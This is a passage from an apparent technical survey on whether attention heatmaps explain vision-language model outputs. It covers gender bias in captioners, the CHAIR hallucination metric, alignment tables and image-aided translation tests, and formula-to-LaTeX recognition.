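The captioner has no attention layer, so Burns and colleagues made heatmaps for the gender words with Grad-CAM and occlusion. They checked whether each heatmap's brightest point lay inside the outline of a person. The pointing results below are for "man", on a test set with equal numbers of men and women.

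| Result, in per cent | Random point | Ordinary training | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender word for women | – | 34.1 | 13.0 |
| Wrong gender word for men | – | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| No gender word for women | – | 19.6 | 29.6 |
| No gender word for men | – | 20.7 | 36.4 |
| Brightest Grad-CAM point on a person | 19.5 | 34.3 | 45.2 |
| Brightest occlusion point on a person | 17.5 | 40.4 | 51.1 |

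With ordinary training, the heatmap's brightest point missed the person in most photographs, although the captioner rarely used the wrong word for men. Burns and colleagues show an example where the captioner correctly wrote "man" while the heatmap was bright on something else. They describe a model that avoids this as "right for the right reasons". Checking only the maps of wrong captions would miss such cases, so it helps to check correct captions of similar scenes too.

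Equalizer reduced the errors for women and moved the bright points towards people, but better-placed bright points don't guarantee fewer errors. In another version, Burns and colleagues made mistakes on gender words count ten times as much in training. The brightest occlusion point for "woman" then fell on a person in 54.1 per cent of photographs, up from 45.3, but the captioner still used the wrong word for 29.8 per cent of women.

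Painting over every person in the images provides more direct evidence, because it leaves no good basis for choosing "man" or "woman". Equalizer still wrote captions about men 1.98 times as often as captions about women, and the ordinary captioner's ratio was above 3.45. However, a captioner that had only learned that "man" is the more common word would also have a ratio of about three.

The surroundings seem to have an effect beyond this general preference for "man". In cases that combined a person with a motorcycle, human captions mentioned a man 40 per cent of the time, and the ordinary captioner did so 81 per cent of the time. For umbrellas, the share with a woman was 40 per cent in human captions and 64 per cent in generated ones, though a general preference for "man" would have lowered it. Part of both increases may still come from the captioner using neutral words less often than people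 do.

A reader can test one caption for this error by hiding first the person and then the snowboard, and comparing how likely the model is to choose "man" or "woman" each time. If hiding the snowboard changes their relative likelihood and hiding the person doesn't, the gender word came from the scene.

### Diffuse and sharp maps

A map spread over the whole image can be appropriate, even though it looks like confusion. Mann and colleagues found scattered attention in about 22 per cent of the correct answers they examined, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?". Conversely, in about 15 of 100 wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention formed one compact spot on the relevant object. In one such case, the attention was on a chair, but the model's answer was that there was no chair.

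The correlation of 0.001 in their main result is between correctness and the number of separate bright regions. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and all words of the answer. They kept the brightest patches that together held 30 per cent of the attention, then counted the connected regions other than the main one. The correlation's 95 per cent confidence interval was −0.034 to 0.036. A second measure, how widely the attention was spread, had a correlation of −0.012 with correctness.

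Neither measure records whether the bright region was on the right object. So the result rules out sharpness as a useful sign of a correct answer in these models, but it does not show whether well-placed attention would be a better one. Averaging over all heads may also hide sharper maps in individual heads.

Attention maps contained some information about correctness. A classifier given the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.725. Nobody could see such a pattern by looking at a heatmap. A classifier given the model's hidden states did much better, with an AUC of 0.956.

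The loss of accuracy after hiding the most-attended patches is harder to interpret, because Mann and colleagues report no comparison with hiding random patches. Some of the loss may come from hiding almost a third of the image, regardless of which patches are hidden.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations and losses of accuracy. It is a second account of the same experiment, with the same three models, 3,090 cases, confidence intervals and code repository, so it adds no independent support.

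Agreement among repeated answers was a better guide to correctness than the sharpness of the map. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, and when all ten agreed, the answer was correct in 90.8 per cent of cases. For a caption, one can sample ten continuations after "a woman holding a". If "clock" appears in only four, the model could easily have chosen another word. If it appears in all ten, the model may still be wrong, but probably not because of chance in choosing the word.

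When the map is diffuse, the most useful check is to compare the word's probability with and without the image. A large difference suggests that the evidence for the word covers much of the scene. If the difference is close to zero and the model has a visual sentinel with a low grounding probability for the word, the word more likely came from the earlier words in the caption.

### A confident map for an absent object

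Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to measure how often captions name objects that aren't there. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an absent object / all captions

One captioning model generated "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and its CHAIRₛ is 1.

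The measure covers 80 kinds of object from COCO. A list of synonyms turns "player" into "person", and a rule prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if a human caption mentions it. Both sources are necessary. Captions usually leave out some of the objects in a scene, and the only tables annotators outlined were dining tables, although people also write "table" for a coffee table.

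CHAIR counts the error in the same way whether a caption calls a donut a "clock" or mentions a bench when nothing in the photograph resembles one, so it can show how often a captioner names absent objects but not why. It also ignores wrong colours, wrong numbers and every object outside its list.

Captioners named an absent object in 7.4 to 17.7 per cent of their captions for the standard COCO test photographs, depending on the model. Better caption scores did not always mean fewer such errors. When one captioner was trained directly to raise its CIDEr score, the score rose from 1.076 to 1.172, but the share of captions naming an absent object also rose, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent.

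To investigate the causes, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the captioners' object words with the predictions of two simpler models. One received only the image and gave each object a probability. The other received only the earlier words and ranked possible next words. Its score for a word is 1 divided by the word's rank, so the third-ranked word scores 1/3.

In one example, the captioner generated "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model ranked "fork" first. The error therefore matches the language model's prediction better than the image model's.

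The researchers repeated the comparison with five versions of one captioner. Versions that named more absent objects tended to make errors that matched the language model, while the better versions made errors that matched the image model. As one version trained, its errors first resembled the language model's and later the image model's.

The same two scores can help explain a single wrong word. If the wrong word is "clock" and the image model also predicts it, something in the photograph probably suggests a clock, either a similar object or the setting. An image model may, for example, predict a sink from the rest of a kitchen. Hiding the bright spot helps to distinguish these two causes. If only the language model ranks the word highly, the earlier words are the likelier source, and the bright spot may have contributed little to the mistake.

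Absent objects appeared at the sixth word on average, in captions that averaged nine words. "Dining table" was the most frequent absent object for nearly all the captioners, often after "sitting" or "top". Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the earlier words may trigger these errors. Position alone is weak evidence for this, because many correct nouns also come late in a caption. Comparing these positions with those of correctly named objects would be more informative.

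The five versions also show how much the errors depended on where attention fell. The full captioner named an absent object in 10.8 per cent of captions. Replacing its attention with a plain average over the grid raised this to 14.2 per cent, and removing the grid of features raised it to 25.7 per cent. Access to detailed features therefore mattered more than the attention weights. The plain average gives every word the same flat map, yet about 86 per cent of captions still named no absent object, so badly placed attention is unlikely to have caused most of the errors.

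A sharp map does not rule out such an error either. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the peak of the attention map barely distinguished hallucinated words from correct ones.

Researchers still use CHAIR, but usually on much longer texts. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies it to 500 random COCO photographs, with descriptions of up to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and asks the models to describe each image in detail.

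Longer descriptions make CHAIRₛ hard to compare with the results from 2018. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets CHAIRᵢ as the probability that a named object is a hallucination. If this probability is 5 per cent and the errors are independent, a caption with three objects has a 14 per cent chance of including at least one hallucinated object. A description with fifteen objects has a 54 per cent chance, even though the model is just as accurate about each object.

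### Writing about one map

A description of a single map should separate what the weights show from what a test has shown.

- Name the word and the model. For a transformer, also name the layer, the heads and the row.
- State how you chose the example and how many other maps you looked at.
- Give the largest weight and its multiple of the uniform value, along with the gate or the share of attention on the image if the model has one.
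- Write "the weights were highest on the hand" instead of "the model saw a clock in her hand".
- Use "because" only after an intervention, and report the result for other regions of the same size.
- To explain why the model chose one word over another, give the probabilities of both words before and after the intervention.
- Limit the conclusion to this word in this photograph unless you have tested a random sample.

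A careful legend, with invented numbers, might read: "At the step that produced 'clock', the largest attention weight was 0.12, about 24 times the uniform value, and lay on the woman's hand. Hiding that region lowered the log probability of 'clock' by 1.4, while hiding each of 99 other regions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Hiding the region on the hand also lowered the log probability of 'donut' by 1.4, so that region does not explain why the model chose 'clock' over 'donut'."

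## Attention maps in translation models that use an image

Some models translate a photograph's caption into another language and take the photograph as an extra input. The photograph can clear up ambiguity in the caption. For example, the English word "player" can refer to a man or a woman, while German uses "Spieler" for a man and "Spielerin" for a woman. Most studies use Multi30K, a dataset of about 30,000 Flickr30k photographs with English captions and their translations into German and other languages.

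Translation models that use an image can produce an attention map for each translated word, as captioning models do for each word in a caption. But they also receive a source sentence that usually names the object, so it is harder to tell whether the translated word depended on the image.

### Alignment tables

The image maps are modeled on an older kind of figure from text translation. Bahdanau and colleagues printed their attention weights as a table with the words of the two sentences along its sides. The table below uses the same layout to show invented weights for a German translation of "a man with a hat". Each row sums to 1.

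| | a | man | with | a | hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ein | **0.80** | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mann | 0.05 | **0.88** | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| mit | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Hut | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | **0.75** |

This table is easier to check than a heatmap. Every weight belongs to a word, so there is no grid to enlarge or place on a photograph. People who know both languages can mark which words translate each other. They can do this even for "mit", which translates "with", although no region of a photograph is correct for that word.

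The usual score is the alignment error rate:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of word pairs that the model links, S the pairs that annotators marked as certain, and P the pairs they marked as at least possible. If the annotators marked only the four bold pairs, the table has an error rate of 0. If the highest weight for "Hut" were on "with" instead, three of the four links would be right, and the error rate would be 1 − (3 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 0.25.

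*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports this score for 508 hand-aligned English and German sentences. The researchers gave each model the correct translation and linked every translated word to the source word with the highest weight. The error rates ranged from 0.34 to 0.39, close to the 0.32 of the Berkeley Aligner, a program built for word alignment.

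Systematic checks also found errors. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) points to one in a figure by Bahdanau and colleagues, where "said" is linked almost equally to "dit" and to the full stop. Averaging all of a Transformer's attention weights produced much worse alignments. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019), this method had an alignment error rate of 50.9 per cent, even after the alignments from both translation directions were combined. Adding an extra attention layer reduced the rate to 27.1 per cent.

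A good alignment is plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) notes that each source word's vector carries information from the whole sentence, much as a grid cell carries information from its surroundings. A bad alignment can reflect something real about the model. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that transformers often attend to uninformative source tokens. This attention controlled how much a prediction drew on the source sentence and how much on the words already translated. These tokens therefore act much like the visual sentinel in captioning.

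### Two attentions in one decoder

Calixto, Liu and Campbell (2017), in *Doubly-Attentive Decoder for Multi-modal Neural Machine Translation*, combined an alignment table and an image map in one model. Their decoder computes one set of attention weights γ over the source words and a separate set α over a 14 × 14 grid of image features. The scoring formula is the same as in captioning, with different learned matrices for words and cells. The decoder then receives two context vectors:

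cₜ = Σᵢ γₜᵢ bᵢ

iₜ = βₜ Σₗ αₜₗ aₗ

Here bᵢ is the vector for source word i, aₗ is the feature vector of grid cell l, and β is a gate like the one in the 2015 captioner, applied only to the image. Since γ and α each sum to 1, the weights alone don't show which input had more influence.

The rule for receptive fields gives each feature vector at this layer of ResNet-50 a window more than 260 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel input for such a grid. Calixto and colleagues nevertheless write that each vector encodes only its own region.

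Their figure shows the image maps beside the alignment table for the same translation, with β in brackets after each word. The gate was high for "Mann" and "Hut" and low for words such as "mit". Across the test translations, β exceeded 0.5 for 20 per cent of the words and 0.8 for 8 per cent. The researchers looked through these words, found mostly concrete nouns, and concluded that the model uses the image when it describes something visible.

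The model also translated better than a version without the image, but the advantage shrank when both were trained on more text. With training only on Multi30K, BLEU was 33.7 without the image and 36.5 with it. After additional training on 4.3 million sentence pairs without images, the scores were 37.8 and 39.0. Adding the extra text to the text-only model's training therefore raised BLEU more than adding images did.

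An earlier experiment shows how little an image map can reveal about a faulty model. In *Multimodal Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Barrault and Bougares (2016) compared separate attention for words and image cells with attention that used the same learned matrices for both. They enlarged and smoothed the image maps as Xu and colleagues had done, but did not crop the photographs, so the maps cover the whole picture.

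The image maps of the two versions looked similar, so they would not have revealed the problem with the shared version. Its alignment tables were incoherent in every example, and its BLEU score was 17.5, compared with 19.7 for a version with separate scoring matrices and 18.6 for text alone.

Image maps can also be wrong without affecting the translations. *Shared Task*, the web page of a 2017 competition in image-aided translation, warns that the image features the organisers first distributed had an error involving inverted rows and columns. If this means the grid was transposed, every map drawn from those features would be reflected across its diagonal. The translations would be just as good, because soft attention adds up the cells without using their order.

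### The source sentence already names the object

Suppose the attention map for the German word "Hut" (hat) is bright on the hat in the photograph. In captioning, this would at least suggest where the model got its evidence, since the photograph is the only input that shows a hat. A translation model also receives the word "hat" in the source sentence, so it may not need the photograph to produce "Hut".

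The map can highlight the right region even if the image has no effect on the translation. When the decoder scores the grid cells, its state already contains information from the source sentence, which the decoder can use to locate the hat in the photograph. It can then translate "hat" from the text and make almost no use of the image features from that region.

The effect of the image becomes visible only when something changes in the input, as in this example with invented probabilities.

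| Source sentence | Photograph | P("Hut") |
|---|---|---|
| "a man with a hat" | Man with a hat | 0.97 |
| "a man with a hat" | Empty street | 0.96 |
| "a man with a [hidden]" | Man with a hat | 0.60 |
| "a man with a [hidden]" | Empty street | 0.05 |

The right photograph raises the log probability of "Hut" by 0.01 when the model is given the full sentence and by 2.48 when "hat" is hidden. The image map could be bright on the hat in both cases. Researchers have tested models both by replacing the photograph and by hiding words.

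### Swapping in the wrong image

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) gave three trained systems 1,014 English sentences, each with either its own photograph or one from another sentence. He shuffled the photographs five times and scored the translations with METEOR.

| How the image enters the model | Right image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| It scales the vectors of the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 |
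| It sets the decoder's initial state | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| The decoder attends to a grid of image features | 55.0 | 53.3 |

Only the system with attention over the grid was clearly sensitive to the photograph. It was also the only one to pass both the METEOR test and a second test, on the probability of the correct translation. Elliott suggests that attending to specific regions may be crucial for using images well. But this system also had the lowest translation score when given the right image.

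A model may score lower with the wrong image because that image misled it, even if the right image didn't help. In one of Elliott's examples, the source describes a man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck. The attention system's translation gave the man a Hawaiian shirt when the model saw the wrong photograph and a bald head when it saw the right one. Both translations left out "Mardi Gras", so the right photograph changed the translation without supplying the missing information.

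Elliott argues that the effects are small because translating Multi30K rarely requires the photograph. The translators who wrote the German sentences had not seen the photographs, and in a study he cites, only 13 per cent of the German test data needed correcting once people took them into account.

### Hiding words in the source

In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019), Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing some English words with a placeholder to make the sentences less informative. They trained new models on the altered sentences and compared the models' French translations with and without the photographs.

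One experiment hid all colour words. On the 247 test sentences that had contained a colour, the text-only model got 32.5 per cent of the colours right, presumably by guessing common ones. Models with attention over the image got 44.5 per cent right, while a model that received the image only as its initial state got 36.5 per cent.

The researchers also kept only the beginning of each sentence. The table gives METEOR scores for a model with attention over both words and image cells. For the last column, they trained and tested the model on mismatched photographs.

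| Source words kept | Text only | Right image | Wrong image at test time | Wrong images throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| First 6 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| First 12 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| All | 70.6 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The image helped most when little text remained. The last column shows that the gain came from the content of the photographs, because a model of the same size did no better than text alone when the photographs never matched. Testing with a wrong image, as in the wrong-image column, can exaggerate the benefit. With four words left, swapping the photograph lowered the score by 6.4 points, although the right photograph had added only 3.7. The model had learned to rely on the image, so it did worse with a wrong image than with none.

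Hiding the main nouns, about a quarter of all words, produced a similar result. The attention model gained 4.2 points from the right photograph in French, 2.7 in German and 1.7 in Czech.

The attention maps changed as well. One English caption had the typo "song" for "son", which the ordinary model translated as "chanson" (song). A model trained with hidden nouns received only a placeholder in place of that word, attended to the child in the photograph and wrote "enfant" (child). In another example, the source mentioned a terrier, grass and a fence. The ordinary model's attention stayed on the dog throughout, while the other model's attention moved to the background and then to the fence as it translated those parts.

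These are a few chosen examples, but they fit the scores. Better image attention helped in training only when the text left something out. Because the masked models are different from ordinary ones, their maps don't show that the ordinary models' maps are reliable. They show that a decoder with two attentions can learn to use the photograph, but not that it does so when the sentence is complete.

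### Whether the gain comes from the image

Many image-aided models still scored slightly better than text-only ones on complete sentences. To find out why, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built a transformer that adds one vector for the whole photograph to each source word's vector, with a learned gate for each number in the photograph's vector.

During training, the average gate value started above 0.5 and gradually fell to almost zero. On the test sentences it was at most 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the photograph had almost no effect on the finished model's translations. The model nevertheless scored 41.96 BLEU on the main English-to-German test, compared with 41.02 for a text-only model.

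Wu and colleagues then replaced the image features with random noise and retrained the models. Across three kinds of model, two languages and three test sets, models with real features beat the text-only model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and models with noise beat it in 13. On the main German test, a transformer with double attention scored 41.45 with real features and 41.53 with noise. An image map from the noise version would be meaningless, even though its translations were just as good.

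The researchers attribute the gain to regularisation: the extra input keeps the model from fitting its small training set too closely. Weight decay, a standard regularisation method that keeps the learned numbers small, gave a text-only model similar scores. Reducing a text-only baseline transformer from 49.1 to 2.6 million learned numbers raised its score from 38.33 to 41.02, a larger gain than any from adding images. The text-only model of Calixto and colleagues had about 200 million, so part of their 2.8-point gain may have a similar cause.

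When Wu and colleagues hid every word on a list of visual words, about 45 per cent of the text, real photographs did help.

| Model, with visual words hidden | BLEU | Average gate |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.39 | – |
| Own photograph | 14.79 | 0.047 |
| Noise instead of the photograph | 11.40 | 0.032 |
| Retrieved photographs | 16.67 | 0.011 |
| Noise instead of retrieved photographs | 12.08 | 0.010 |

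The researchers take the higher gates as a sign that the models now used the image. But the gates were almost as high for noise, which contains no information about the sentence, so a high gate doesn't show that the image contributed anything useful. A gate near zero does show that the image barely entered the mixture. A gate's effect also depends on the size of the vectors. In another model, Wu and colleagues found that the image vector was about ten times smaller than the text vector, so even an open gate had little effect. The same caution applies to the values of β that Calixto and colleagues printed after each word.

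### Sentences that need the photograph

Recent work concentrates on sentences that are ambiguous without the image. In *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted English sentences into those that are unambiguous ("The speed limit is 30"), those with an ambiguous word that the rest of the sentence clarifies ("He sat on the bank of the river"), and those that need the photograph ("He is holding a bat"). They translated 344 such sentences into Chinese with Qwen3.5-9B and scored the results with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality.

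| Source sentence | Number | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 104 | 89.19 | 89.51 |
| Ambiguous word, settled by the text | 78 | 87.31 | 87.45 |
| Ambiguous word, settled by the image | 162 | 82.79 | 86.85 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the last group. For example, in "The dummies need to be cleaned", the model translated "dummies" as mannequins without the photograph and correctly as babies' dummies with it. The researchers selected sentences for this purpose, so the share that needs an image is probably much smaller in ordinary text. That share also depends on the target language, since a photograph of a bat is unnecessary if the language uses the same word for the animal and the sports equipment.

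In other studies, the benefit of images varies with the material. *CaMMT* tested five vision-language models on captions about regional cultures and found that images generally improved the translations. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova, 2026) found that relevant images helped six models with ambiguous words, but not consistently in other areas such as technical documentation.

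Ambiguous sentences also make the best test cases for image maps. *ImgMT* (2026) describes CoMMuTE, a set of 155 ambiguous English sentences, each with two photographs and a translation for each meaning. If the model translates "bat" the same way with both photographs, the location of the highlighted region explains little about the translation. If it translates "bat" as the animal with one photograph and as the sports equipment with the other, the word depended on the image, and a deletion test can then show whether it depended on the highlighted region.

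### Formulas and their symbols

A model that converts a picture of a formula into markup has no source sentence to copy from, and most of its output symbols have an exact place in the image. *Image-to-Markup Generation with Coarse-to-Fine Attention* (Deng, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2016) adapted the 2015 captioner to write LaTeX, the markup language used for most mathematical papers. The model was trained and tested on about 100,000 formulas from published papers. Its output is easy to check, because a program can turn the markup back into a picture and compare it with the original.

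The image makes the markup much easier to predict. A model without the image had a perplexity of 5.22, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.19 for the correct next symbol. With the image, the perplexity was 1.11 and the typical probability was 0.90.

For each visible symbol, Deng and colleagues marked the centre of mass of the attention weights, which is the average position of the cells weighted by their attention. One could count how often this point lies on the right symbol over thousands of formulas, but the paper shows only examples and doesn't report such a count. The centre can also be misleading, because if the weights for "x" in "x + x" are split evenly between the two letters, it falls on the plus sign.

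Markup also contains symbols that don't appear in the image. The formula x² is written as x, ^, {, 2 and }, but only the x and the 2 are visible. In *Pattern Generation Strategies for Improving Recognition of Handwritten Mathematical Expressions* (2019), attention was weaker for the invisible braces than for visible symbols. *Improving Attention-Based Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition with Scale Augmentation and Drop Attention* (2020) explains that a model can write "{" after "^" without using the attended features. The brace is like "of" after "a group" in a caption, except that the markup rules specify in advance which symbols have no place in the image.

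Cell size mattered more than in most captioning results. With Deng and colleagues' fine grid, which had one cell for every 8 × 8 pixels, the model reproduced 77.5 per cent of the test formulas exactly. With cells of 32 × 32 pixels, which can contain several symbols, it reproduced only 44.4 per cent exactly.

In another version, the model chose one large cell for each symbol and attended only to the 16 small cells inside it, out of an average of 355. It still reproduced 74.9 per cent of the formulas. All the other cells had a weight of exactly zero, so the features entering the decoder at that step must have come from the chosen region. This is stronger evidence than a bright spot on a soft map, but it doesn't fully locate the information, because an LSTM runs along each row of the grid before attention and mixes information between cells. Without this LSTM, accuracy was only 53.5 per cent.

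Formulas also allow a cleaner intervention than hiding part of a photograph. One can replace a "2" with a "3" of the same size instead of covering it with a grey square, and the image still shows an ordinary formula. If the output changes from "2" to "3" and the other symbols stay the same, that output symbol depended on the ink at that position. For comparison, one can change a different digit in the same row.
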